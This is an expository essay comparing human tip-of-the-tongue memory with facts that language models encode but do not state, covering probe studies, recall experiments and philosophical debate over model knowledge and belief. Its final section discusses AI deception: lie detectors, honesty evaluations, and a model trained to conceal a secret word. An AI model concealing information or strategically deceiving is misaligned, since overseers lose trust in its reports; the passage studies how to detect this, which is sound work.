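In *Engram Cells Retain Memory Under Retrograde Amnesia*, Ryan and colleagues (2015) looked for a memory in the brain itself. They used a genetic technique to label the cells active in part of a mouse's hippocampus while it learned that a certain chamber gave electric shocks, and to make those cells respond to light. Straight after training, some mice received a drug that stops the brain from making the proteins it normally needs to stabilise a new memory.

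When these mice returned to the chamber the next day, they froze much less than untreated mice, which suggests that they did not remember the shocks. But when the researchers used light to activate the labelled cells in a different chamber, where the mice had not been shocked, the treated mice froze about as much as the untreated ones. The treated mice's labelled cells lacked the strengthened connections that normally follow learning. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections between cells stores the memory, and that strengthening those connections lets the animal retrieve it.

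In Tulving and Pearlstone's terms, the memory seems to have been available but inaccessible, since even the chamber, the best natural cue, did not bring it back. The experiment therefore suggests that a memory can remain even when every ordinary reminder has failed. It also counts to some extent against Frise's claim that memory mostly stores fragments, because activating the cells brought back a learned response. But freezing does not show how much the mouse remembered about the chamber, or whether it would have had to reconstruct the details.

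It is also unclear whether the treated mice still *knew* that the chamber was dangerous. If knowing requires only that the information is in memory, they did. But a mouse that walks calmly into the chamber cannot use the information to avoid a shock, and would never have recovered it without a laboratory's help. The Ancona speaker, by contrast, can recognise the surname if somebody says it and will probably recall it unaided. If she knows the surname and the mouse does not know about the chamber, the difference must be in how each can use the information, because on this evidence both still have it in memory.

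## Facts that language models encode but do not state

A language model can give a wrong answer even when its internal activity contains enough information to identify the right one. Several research groups have compared such failures with tip-of-the-tongue states. One advantage of studying models is that anyone with a copy of a model can inspect every step of its computation, which nobody can do with the Ancona speaker's memory.

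### How a model answers and what a probe reads

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete. In greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token. In sampling, it picks at random according to the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

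The model computes these probabilities by passing the text through a few dozen layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The activations depend on the text, but the model's parameters, which training has fixed, are the same for every question. Any fact the model has learned must be in its parameters, and researchers look for signs of it in the activations.

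A probe is a small classifier trained to extract information from a model's activations. Researchers might give a model many questions with proposed answers, half of them right, and record its activations for each. They then look for a weighted sum of the activations that separates the right answers from the wrong ones. If the same weighted sum also works on new questions, the activations contain some information about which answers are right.

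### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measure how well a model knows a fact by how well it ranks answers. They think a single answer is a poor test because it depends on the decoding method and the wording of the question. Instead, they collect many plausible answers, score each one, and compare every correct answer with every incorrect one:

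K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The full definition averages K over different wordings of the question, but the experiment used only one wording. A stricter measure, K*, is 1 if the correct answer ranks above the incorrect one in every pair and 0 otherwise.

The value of K depends on how the answers are scored. An external score uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Gekhman and colleagues tried the probability of the whole answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model replies "correct" when asked whether a given answer is right. An internal score can also use the model's activations, and for this they used a probe's estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct. They say a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if its average K is higher with the internal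 score than with any external one, by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose a model's training text mentioned a woman whose surname is Ancona, and someone asks the model for her surname. All the scores in this table are invented.

| Candidate | Correct? | Probability of the answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascoli | No | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Ancona | Yes | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Arezzo | No | 0.10 | 0.10 |
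| Treves | No | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Ms Ancona | Yes | 0.01 | 0.30 |

Two correct and three incorrect candidates make six pairs. The model gives "Ancona" a higher probability than "Arezzo" and "Treves" but a lower one than "Ascoli", and it gives "Ms Ancona" a lower probability than all three, so K is 2/6, or about 0.33. The probe, which reads the model's activations, scores both correct answers above all three incorrect ones, so K is 1 by that measure, even though the model would usually answer "Ascoli".

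One question in the experiment was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and the model Gemma 2 gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.76. K was 0.375 when computed from the probability of the answer, 0.625 from the model's judgments of proposed answers, and 1 from the probe's scores. But the probe gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%, so a 50% threshold would have excluded every answer. K was still 1 because the wrong answers scored even lower, so perfect knowledge in this sense does not require confidence in the right answer.

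### A thousand attempts

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked each model roughly 1,700 questions about people's spouses, product manufacturers, musicians' record labels and book authors, because such answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, added the correct answer from their dataset if it had not appeared, and used another language model to grade them all.

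The probe's K was higher than the best external K for every model and every type of question. The average gap was 40% in relative terms, which is the difference between a K of 0.50 and one of 0.70. It ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe still ranked it above every wrong candidate. The figure falls to 7.2% if we count only the cases where no other wording of the correct answer appeared and the model gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Chance would produce few such cases. With 100 wrong candidates, for instance, a random ranking would put the correct answer first about 1% of the time.

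The 40% gap is between two ways of recognising a correct answer, because the best external score was always the model's own judgement of a proposed answer. The 9% figure concerns answers that the probe can recognise but the model does not produce, so it is closer to the case of the Ancona speaker, who can pick the surname from a list but cannot come up with it.

People also generally find recognition easier than recall, so it is not surprising that a model's activations can distinguish an answer it does not give. Its failure to produce the answer in 1,000 attempts is more surprising, but those attempts were unlike a person's prolonged search. The Ancona speaker remembers that she has already rejected "Arezzo", whereas the model starts each attempt with no record of the earlier ones, so it keeps repeating a wrong answer that has a high probability.

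The experiment also differs from human recognition in that the Ancona speaker recognises the name herself and can then use it. In the experiment, a probe that the researchers built identifies the answer, and the model may still judge it wrong when asked. A closer human parallel would be a brain scan that picked out "Ancona" while the speaker denied that it was the name. The probe also had an advantage over the model's own judgement, because the researchers trained it on 2,000 labelled examples of the same four types of question. Some of the 40% gap may come from that training.

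### From a readable answer to a stored one

A probe can succeed by learning the answers during its own training, even if the model does not contain them. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a check that Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. Researchers train a second probe on the same activations, but with random labels instead of the correct ones. If this control probe does nearly as well, the original probe's success is little evidence that the model contains the answers. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

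Comparing probes with control probes can completely change the conclusion drawn from a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), probes used to read the colours of objects from models' activations had the right colour among their ten best guesses at least 82% of the time in six tests, but there were only about eight colours to choose from, and the control probes did as well or better. On a task about the categories that words belong to, by contrast, the best probes scored at least 93% and their controls no more than 20%.

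Gekhman and colleagues kept the facts in the probe's training questions separate from those in the test, so the probe could not have learned from its training that Volvo makes the B58 bus. But it could still have learned something general that tends to accompany correct answers. The correct training examples all matched the dataset's answers exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a setting that makes unusual answers more likely. The probe may therefore have partly learned what the dataset's answers look like, which would help it pick out a correct answer the researchers had added from the same dataset.

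*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) limits such clues by training its probe on pairs of statements that differ only in one name, such as a true and a false author for the same book, and testing it on different facts. A probe could still detect how often the names in a statement occur together in the model's training text. That frequency would be a clue to the truth, but it might also be part of what it means for a model to have stored the fact.

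Even if the activations contain the answer, the model may not use it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes between what a probe reads and what drives a model's behaviour, in an experiment where prompts tell models to answer truthfully or deceptively. The same distinction applies to factual recall. When Gekhman and colleagues used their probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% with greedy decoding to 23.7%, and to 32.0% when they added any missing correct answers to the list. These gains show that someone with a probe can use the information, but not that it affects what the model says.

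To find out whether activations affect an answer, researchers have to change them. In activation patching, they copy activations from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. In 2024, Biran and colleagues asked models two-step questions, such as which city is the capital of the country where a certain singer was born. The models often worked out the country in their early layers and took the second step only in late ones. Copying activations from a later layer back into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. The copied activations were the model's own, so the researchers had not supplied the missing fact. Similarly, the light in the mouse experiment activated cells that were already part of the mouse's memory.

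Whether the model ever uses a fact matters little to whether the fact is in the model, because a trace can exist without being used. It matters more to the comparison with the Ancona speaker, whose trace of the surname will produce the name as soon as the block ends. A probe could read information that would never lead the model to an answer.

### Storage or recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) avoid these difficulties by testing only what models say. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, for example that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. They counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it after reading the text before it, typically about 100 words. The model could complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact, without reasoning step by step first, and had to be right in more than half of its gradable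 responses.

To count as knowing the fact, a model had to answer four questions correctly without that text. Two asked, in different words, where Oasis played its first gig, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

The strongest of the 13 models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. But without reasoning they failed to recall 26% to 34% of them, and with reasoning they still failed on 11% to 12%. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures made up a growing share of the remaining errors.

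The gap between encoding and recall was clearest for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of facts from Wikipedia's most visited pages and 94.5% of those from its least visited ones. Among the facts it encoded, it could recall 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning, but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Earlier researchers had usually taken errors about rare facts as a sign that models had not stored those facts.

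This experiment resembles Tulving and Pearlstone's, with the Wikipedia passage in place of the category name. But a 100-word passage is a much richer cue than "weapons" and may sometimes let a model work out an answer it has not stored, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess.

Their definitions also make failures of recall look common. A model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but it must pass all four questions to count as knowing it. If a model passed each question 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass all four only 81% of the time and seem unable to recall nearly a fifth of the facts it had encoded. This effect can't easily explain the gap between popular and rare facts, since the same standard applied to both.

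### Facts that work in one direction

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues described the "reversal curse," in which a model trained on text that says "A is B" often cannot answer "What is B?" The result suggested that models store the connection between two things in only one direction. Later papers variously attributed this to the way models learn to predict text from left to right, the course of their training, or the order in which facts usually appear in the data.

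The effect is now smaller, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74% when it reversed the order. Letting the model reason first reduced the difference from about 9 percentage points to 2. These figures are consistent with the original finding, because training data may state a well-known fact in both directions, whereas Berglund and colleagues studied models that had learned a fact in only one.

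When the questions were multiple-choice, the reverse ones were no harder than the direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it in one.

A simpler explanation is that a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can check where Oasis played its first gig, which uses the fact in its original direction. Jack could do the same if someone suggested his neighbour's name, because he can recall her apartment from it. Success at multiple choice therefore shows that the model can use the fact to check an answer, not that it has a second connection from the club to the band.

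### Reasoning before answering

Many recent models can produce a long passage of reasoning before they answer. This can help with mathematics, but also with questions that have no intermediate steps, such as where Oasis first played. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning let models designed for it recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. This suggests that most of the benefit came from better access to stored facts. As they acknowledge, models might also have inferred some answers from related facts, and a model that has not encoded a fact probably has fewer related facts to use.

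In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated how reasoning helps models recall facts. They sampled up to 100 answers to each question from three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. Turning reasoning on always raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it. With 100 attempts, a few correct answers may be lucky guesses, but accuracy on a single attempt also improved.

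Part of the benefit did not depend on the content of the reasoning. The researchers replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy still rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the extra computation seems to matter. Beyond about 2,000 tokens, more repetition reduced the benefit on the first set. The closest parallel in human recall is waiting a few moments for a name to come to mind, though nothing suggests that waiting works in the same way.

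The rest of the benefit came from recalling related facts. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name, "Jitari Malla", for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then switched reasoning off and gave the model the list without the statement that identified the tenth king. It still answered correctly, but when they replaced the list with meaningless text of similar length, it named the seventh king.

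The Ancona speaker's list of cities is a similar attempt to recall something through related things. Both methods can also go wrong. In Huebert and colleagues' experiments, people in a tip-of-the-tongue state were often mistaken about the first letter, and a search that starts from a wrong letter is unlikely to succeed. Models invent facts while they reason. On one set of questions, 71.1% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because harder questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

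Models do not automatically reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that adding the instruction "think step-by-step" improved a reasoning model's recall by just over 1% on two sets of questions, but did not improve its mathematics. The paper also finds that further training that rewards correct answers can teach models to use their stored facts better.

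### Supplying the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison with tip-of-the-tongue states in *On the Tip of the Tongue*. The first sound of a missing word is an especially good cue for people in that state, so the researchers gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They excluded single-token answers because the cue would be the whole answer. The cue corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. A random first token lowered accuracy.

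However, a token can reveal much more than a sound, since it may be a whole first name. Even one letter can be enough for a good guess. A model that completes "P" as "Paris" when asked which city hosted the 1900 Olympics may have recalled the answer or just guessed a likely city that begins with P.

A further result suggests that the cue often helps with recall. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned without any cue, at least one of 16 attempts was correct for 77% of the errors that the cue had corrected. The model could therefore often reach these answers without help, though only someone who already knew the answer could tell which attempt was right.

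The researchers also compared correct cues with incorrect ones. They gave a model each question twice, once with the start of the correct answer ("P" for Paris) and once with the start of an answer to another question of the same type ("L" for London). They used questions for which the correct start was not among the model's likely choices, and matched the two starts by the probability the model assigned them.

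This test is much like the one in which a friend confidently announces a wrong surname, and the models behaved more like the stranger, who accepts it, than like the Ancona speaker. Llama 3.1 changed its original answer in 74% of cases after a correct start and in 78% after an incorrect one. But the four models tested continued the correct start more confidently than the incorrect one in 60% to 67% of cases, against 50% by chance. They therefore had some information favouring the correct answer beyond what the cue gave them, though often not enough to keep them from following a wrong cue. The test is harder for models than for the speaker, because the researchers put the wrong start into the model's own answer, whereas the speaker only hears the wrong name and can reject it.

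Without the cue, models rarely found the correct start. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 try 36 different first characters, it usually continued its own wrong start more confidently than the correct one.

None of this shows that models have anything like the feeling that the answer is about to come. Models are most uncertain at the first token, and high uncertainty there predicts a wrong answer fairly well. This differs from a feeling of knowing, which is a sense that the right answer is in memory. Calderon and colleagues compare their multiple-choice results with the feeling of knowing, but people report that feeling before they see the options. A closer test would be to ask a model whether it would recognise the answer before showing it the options.

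The two cases also differ in how long the difficulty lasts. The Ancona speaker could produce the name yesterday and will be able to again in a few moments. A model's parameters do not change between questions, so if it gives the right answer a very low probability today, it will do so tomorrow. Its difficulty is more like Jack's standing inability to name the person in 23-H than like a temporary block.

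### Naming an object from its description

Brown and McNeill read out definitions and asked students for the words. In *Before the Word*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) did something similar with three small language models and descriptions of 200 ordinary objects. Each model, like Jack, sometimes failed to produce the name from the description but could match the name to the right description when given four to choose from. This happened in 33 to 65 cases, depending on the model.

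He used activation patching to see what the description contributed. He copied a model's activations from the description into a prompt that contained only "this object", and measured how much more probable the correct name became. Copying the activations for the whole description raised the name's probability much more than copying activations for descriptions of other objects. This happened even for names the model had failed to produce, though the increase was smaller than for comparable names it had produced.

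Copying activations for every token in a description comes close to giving the model the description itself, so the large increases do not show that the model had already worked out the name. When Cárdenas Piepereit copied activations for only the last token before the answer, the effect was small halfway through the layers and larger near the end. Another method, which asks the model to put a copied activation into words, did barely better than chance. He therefore concludes only that activations can carry information about a name that the model does not produce, and treats the tip-of-the-tongue state as an analogy.

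The increase may have been smaller for failed names because the activations carried less information about them, or because these names are harder for the model to produce regardless of what the activations carry. On the two-step account of human speech, naming fails at the second step, when the speaker has to retrieve the word's sound. A language model has no separate step for this, so its naming failures need not occur at a corresponding point.

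## Whether to call such facts a model's knowledge or belief

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model can know an answer perfectly and still never give it. Whether "know" is the right word depends partly on the same disagreements that arise in the Ancona case.

In an invented example, someone asks a model for the surname of an obscure novel's author. The right answer is "Ancona", but the model answers "Ascoli", and none of 1,000 further attempts gives "Ancona". Yet a probe trained on other facts ranks "Ancona" above every wrong name.

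### Four verdicts on the novel

Someone who thinks the Ancona speaker both knows and believes could say the same of the model, on the grounds that its parameters contain the author's name and something masks the belief. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) suggests a way to apply the distinction between dispositional and occurrent belief to models. A model's dispositional representations would be in its parameters, and its occurrent ones would be in the activations that a prompt produces.

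But the case for a masked belief in the speaker relied on her having accepted and used the name before the block. The model may never have accepted the name or given the right answer. Training adjusts a model to predict text, whether the text is true or false, so a claim can leave a trace without being endorsed. There is also no obvious mask. The most likely obstacle is that the model associates the novel more strongly with "Ascoli". This association is in the same parameters as the right answer, so it is more like a feature of the model itself than an external mask, such as the packing around a fragile glass.

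The capacity-tendency account needs less history. The model has no tendency to answer "Ancona", but it might have the capacity to get the author right. The speaker could exercise that capacity during the block by recognising the name, but in the model's case only the probe has picked out "Ancona" so far. If the model answers yes when someone asks whether Ancona wrote the novel, and no for other names, it has one reliable way to get the right answer. If it answers no for "Ancona", only the researchers can get the author right, by using the model and the probe together.

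Those who denied that the speaker knows the surname had to explain how she regains knowledge without learning anything. This is less of a problem with the model, because it regains nothing by waiting and 1,000 attempts give it ample opportunity to recall the name. The view that it neither knows nor believes the answer is therefore more plausible than the same view of the speaker. A milder form of the problem arises if a reworded question brings out the name, since the model would then know the author under one prompt and not under another. Gekhman and colleagues used only one wording of each question, so their result does not rule out this possibility.

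Task-relative access carries over to models most easily, because it requires no assumption about how memory stores a name. However, each row of an access table describes a task that the model itself performs, so the probe's ranking does not belong in the table. If the model rejects "Ancona" whenever someone suggests it, the table may have no row that contains the author's name.

| View | If the model accepts "Ancona" when someone suggests it | If the model rejects "Ancona" |
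|---|---|---|
| It knows, and something masks its belief | The belief shows in one task | The mask hides the belief completely |
| It knows without believing | It knows but does not clearly believe | It has no clear capacity, so it does not clearly know |
| It does not know until it recalls the name | The suggestion gives it knowledge that it lacked | It neither knows nor believes |
| It knows for some tasks only | It knows for the task of recognition | It knows for no task that anyone has tried |

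On most of these views, what the model does with the suggested name matters more than how the probe ranks it.

### Five definitions and a survey

All four verdicts assume that "know" can apply to a model. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) restates five definitions of knowledge from philosophy for language models. It counts a model as believing a statement if the model has high confidence in it compared with the alternatives, for example more confidence that Berlin is the capital of Germany than that Hamburg is.

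They also surveyed 105 people, about half of them philosophers and just over a third computer scientists. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a short version of each definition. The table counts 4 and 5 as agreement and 1 and 2 as disagreement.

| Definition | A model knows that *p* if and only if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| True belief | *p* is true, and the model believes *p* and everything that follows from it, and nothing that implies that it is false | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
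| Justified true belief | *p* is true, the model believes it, and there is a justification that people can at least partly interpret | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Basic knowledge | The model's "knowledge bank" includes *p* | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
| Intellectual virtue | *p* is true, and the model believes it only because it aims at the truth | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Successful prediction | The model probably has true beliefs about *p* and its relevant consequences | 60% disagreed | 36% disagreed, 31% agreed |

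The first definition requires a model to believe everything that follows from *p*, which is very strict. The survey did not mention this requirement, and the definition might have received less support if it had. In one example, Llama 3 said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs, but also that mammals do not lay eggs. Fierro and colleagues conclude that it does not know that platypuses are mammals by the first definition, though it does by the last, because mammals usually do not lay eggs. Many people would give the same four answers, meaning "mammals do not lay eggs" as a generalisation with exceptions, and nobody would say that they did not know what a platypus was.

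Four of the definitions require belief, so the entailment thesis follows from them. The exception is basic knowledge, which Fierro and colleagues attribute to Timothy Williamson, although Williamson himself accepts the thesis.

In the case of the novel, these definitions do not settle whether the model believes that Ancona wrote it. The model's outputs show more confidence in "Ascoli", but the probe scores "Ancona" higher, and the definition of belief does not specify which of these measures the model's confidence. Intellectual virtue, the definition that both groups liked, is also among the hardest to apply, because there is no established test of whether a model arrived at an answer by aiming at the truth.

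When asked whether current models know anything, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while the computer scientists split almost evenly (34% yes, 31% no). More people in both groups, 24% of philosophers and 55% of computer scientists, thought that models could know things in theory. The groups were small, and 11% of the philosophers is only about six people. Fierro and colleagues suggest that the two professions disagree because they favour different definitions. The professions also differ in expertise, with most of the computer scientists reporting a better understanding of language models and most of the philosophers a better understanding of the theory of knowledge.

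### Whether a model has beliefs at all

To assess whether ChatGPT has beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They answer yes to the first question and leave the second open.

For the first part, they collect five conditions from philosophical theories of representation. The internal states must:

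1. carry information about the world;
2. affect what the system does;
3. take part in something like ordinary reasoning;
4. have a structure that matches the structure of what they represent; and
5. result from a process of selection, such as evolution or training.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. When the researchers changed the activations for a square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using this information. The probes' accuracy alone would not have shown this, because the probes might have computed the board from a record of the moves in the activations.

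For the novel, the information condition seems to hold, but nobody has shown that the information affects anything the model does. The comparison with Othello-GPT therefore gives more support to the claim that models can represent facts than to the claim that this model represents this fact.

Goldstein and Levinstein then consider two theories of belief. According to interpretationism, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. They see instability as the most serious obstacle to attributing beliefs to a model on this theory, because a small change to a prompt can change what the model says. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps a model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and says different things because it does not always say what it believes. They add that models now carry out long programming tasks, which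 is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and plans, though users set the goals and each session typically starts without memory of earlier ones.

Interpretationism does not support attributing a hidden belief about the author to the model. The model's behaviour suggests that it believes "Ascoli", if it believes anything about the matter. A strong recent defence of belief in models leads to the same conclusion. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) reports an argument by Cappelen and Dever (2025) that people are right to say that chatbots answer questions, and that nobody can answer a question without the beliefs and intentions that make answering a coherent act. In this case, the model's answer is "Ascoli". A defender of the hidden belief could borrow Armstrong's proposal about Kate and say that the model has contradictory beliefs. The proposal fits the model better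 than it fits Kate, because the model, unlike Kate, gives a wrong answer.

Representationalism, which locates beliefs in internal states, more easily allows for a belief that behaviour does not show. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that even on this theory, an internal state must play the right role in the system to be a belief.

They also discuss an argument by the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that people believe something only if they can give it up in response to strong evidence. When a user supplies new evidence, a model's activations change but its parameters do not. By Helton's standard, a model could therefore have occurrent beliefs but no dispositional ones. A sleeping person, by contrast, has many dispositional beliefs and perhaps no occurrent ones. If Helton is right, a name that exists only in the parameters is not something the model believes. One could object that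 further training would change the parameters, but it is doubtful that this counts as the model's own ability.

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that language agents (programs built around a language model) can have beliefs and desires on almost all of the theories it surveys. It distinguishes *narrow* dispositionalism, which counts only dispositions to act and to form other mental states, from *wide* dispositionalism, which also counts dispositions to have conscious experiences. Schwitzgebel's theory is wide, and the Ancona speaker was an in-between case partly because of dispositions to have experiences, such as relief on hearing the name. Nobody has shown that a language model has such experiences. So when a model can't produce the author's name, there is less reason to say that it has the belief than that the speaker does, even if models have many other beliefs.

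### Four standards for a belief-like representation

It would help to have a test for when something inside a model deserves to be called a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four standards, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- accuracy: the beliefs that researchers read from the model are mostly true on subjects where it ought to have true beliefs;
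- coherence: they are consistent with one another, and rewording a sentence does not change them;
- uniformity: the same method of reading them works across subjects, from cities to arithmetic; and
- use: the model tends to rely on the representation, in the way one relies on a belief, when it produces text.

No single standard is enough. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) built probes that separated true from false statements with high accuracy, but none of the statements contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something other than truth that correlated with it in the original statements.

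They illustrate the use standard with a model choosing what to take out in the rain. If researchers change its internal state so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false, and the model then recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, that is evidence that it was using the original belief.

The model's supposed belief about the novel's author clearly does badly on the standard of use. A belief that Ancona wrote the novel should make the model more likely to answer "Ancona", but any such effect was too weak to produce the name even once. The other standards are mostly untested. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe on the same four types of question they tested it on, so nobody knows whether it would work on other subjects. They also did not test whether its results stayed consistent when they reworded a question. Accuracy has the best support, although even there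 the probe gave the correct maker of the Volvo bus less than a 50% chance of being right.

But Herrmann and Levinstein apply their standards to a model's general way of representing truth, not to each fact, and they require only that the model *tend* to use it. A model might have a representation of truth that guides most of its answers but not this one. The author's name would then be an exception within a working system of beliefs, much as a blocked surname is. If the model has no such system, there is little reason to call this fact a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any model has such a system, and they cite some evidence against uniformity, since the pattern that marks truth seems to differ even between closely related types of statement.

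Part of the case for uniformity is convenience, since researchers could not easily work with a representation that they had to read differently for every subject. Nobody would conclude that a person lacked beliefs about geography just because a brain scanner needed a different setting to detect them. A model may therefore fail this standard because of the probe's limits. Failing the use standard is more serious, because most theories treat guiding action as part of what belief is.

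Measuring a model's confidence is no easier. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Keeling and Street (2025) that every main method is unreliable. One problem is that models assign probabilities to strings of tokens, while confidence is about what a sentence means. "Ancona", "Ms Ancona" and "the author is Ancona" are different strings that give the same answer, and there is no agreed way to convert their separate probabilities into a degree of belief.

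### Doing without both words

Some critics think neither "know" nor "believe" applies to a language model. Herrmann and Levinstein quote Murray Shanahan's claim that a basic model does not really know anything because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction". They reply that this confuses what training rewards with how a model obtains the reward. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet people have true beliefs, partly because these helped their ancestors survive. Representing facts could similarly help a model predict text. Millière and Buckner call the critics' inference the redescription fallacy, and add that developers train models for other purposes after the models have learned to predict text.

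This reply defeats an argument against the view that models have beliefs, but gives no reason to think that they do. A critic can also accept evidence of prediction but reject the word "belief". *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model's outputs fit a single underlying set of beliefs, and concedes that a sceptic could accept all its results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

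One can ask whether a model represents a fact without using the word "knowledge" or "belief". Millière and Buckner describe two conditions that theories of representation widely share. An internal state must carry information about something, and the system must use that information. Researchers can test both. To find out whether a model represents a subject as singular or plural, they first check whether a probe can read this from the model's activations for a sentence beginning "The keys to the cabinet". They then remove the information and see whether the model starts to write "is" where it should write "are".

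In this neutral vocabulary, people on all sides can accept that the activations in the novel example carry information favouring "Ancona", but that this information influences the answer too little for the name ever to appear. Other philosophers have proposed compromises between the neutral vocabulary and the ordinary words. According to Millière and Buckner, David Chalmers (2025) recommends looking for "generalized propositional attitudes", which share some but not all features of human beliefs and desires. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the words "belief" and "knowledge" without implying that an AI system has a mind or consciousness.

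A further compromise is tacit knowledge, which Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, takes from the philosopher Martin Davies. A program with *explicit* knowledge looks up a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" in a database. A system that merely *conforms* to a rule behaves as the rule describes, whatever happens inside it. A system with *tacit* knowledge falls between the two. It contains no written statement of the rule, but something inside it corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour. Budding's evidence includes an experiment in which researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model's answers then put the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower, so the edited fact was affecting its other answers.

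A fact that a model holds but does not state counts as tacit knowledge only if it influences what the model does, and there is no evidence that the author's name has any such influence. If editing the name also changed the model's other answers, such as those about the author's nationality or the titles of her other books, there would be a good case that the model tacitly knows who wrote the novel. Budding acknowledges that philosophers dispute whether tacit knowledge is knowledge at all, because a system can have it without the concepts needed to state what it knows.

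### Lies, tests and outside instruments

The neutral description leaves some practical questions unanswered. To judge a model's honesty, people need to know more than what information it carries and uses. When the model names Ascoli as the novel's author, it might be lying, be mistaken, or have failed to recall the right name.

A lie requires saying something one believes is false. On the view that the model believes "Ancona" behind a mask, its answer contradicts its belief, so a careless definition of lying would count the answer as a lie. But people who give Buffalo Bill's real surname as "Hickock" are not lying, even though "Cody" is in their memory, because "Cody" plays no part in their decision to say "Hickock". If the model has no belief about the author, or believes the author was Ascoli, its answer is an ordinary mistake.

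*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that whether a model is strategically deceiving someone depends on what it believes, and that a model's beliefs are often harder to determine than those of people or animals. A model's apparent beliefs change easily with context, and it may take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.

Two honesty tests could therefore disagree about the novel. MASK, an evaluation of lying, assumes that researchers can elicit a model's beliefs and compare its statements with them. If they elicit the belief by asking a plain question, the model answers "Ascoli" both times and passes. A lie detector that relied on the probe would detect that the model's internal state favoured "Ancona", and might classify the answer as a lie. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that inconsistent outputs may be evidence of lying, but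 failures of recall can also make a model answer the same question in different ways.

*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) describes a model that does conceal something. Researchers trained it to play a version of the game Taboo, in which it gives clues to a secret word, such as "dance", without saying it. They could recover the word from the model's internal states. The secret word guides the clues, and the model leaves it out because of its training. In the case of the novel, there is no evidence that an unstated answer guides what the model says or that training led the model to withhold it. To distinguish concealment from failed recall, an evaluator should look for signs that the unstated answer is affecting what the model says, and check whether the model gives the answer when it has no reason to withhold it.

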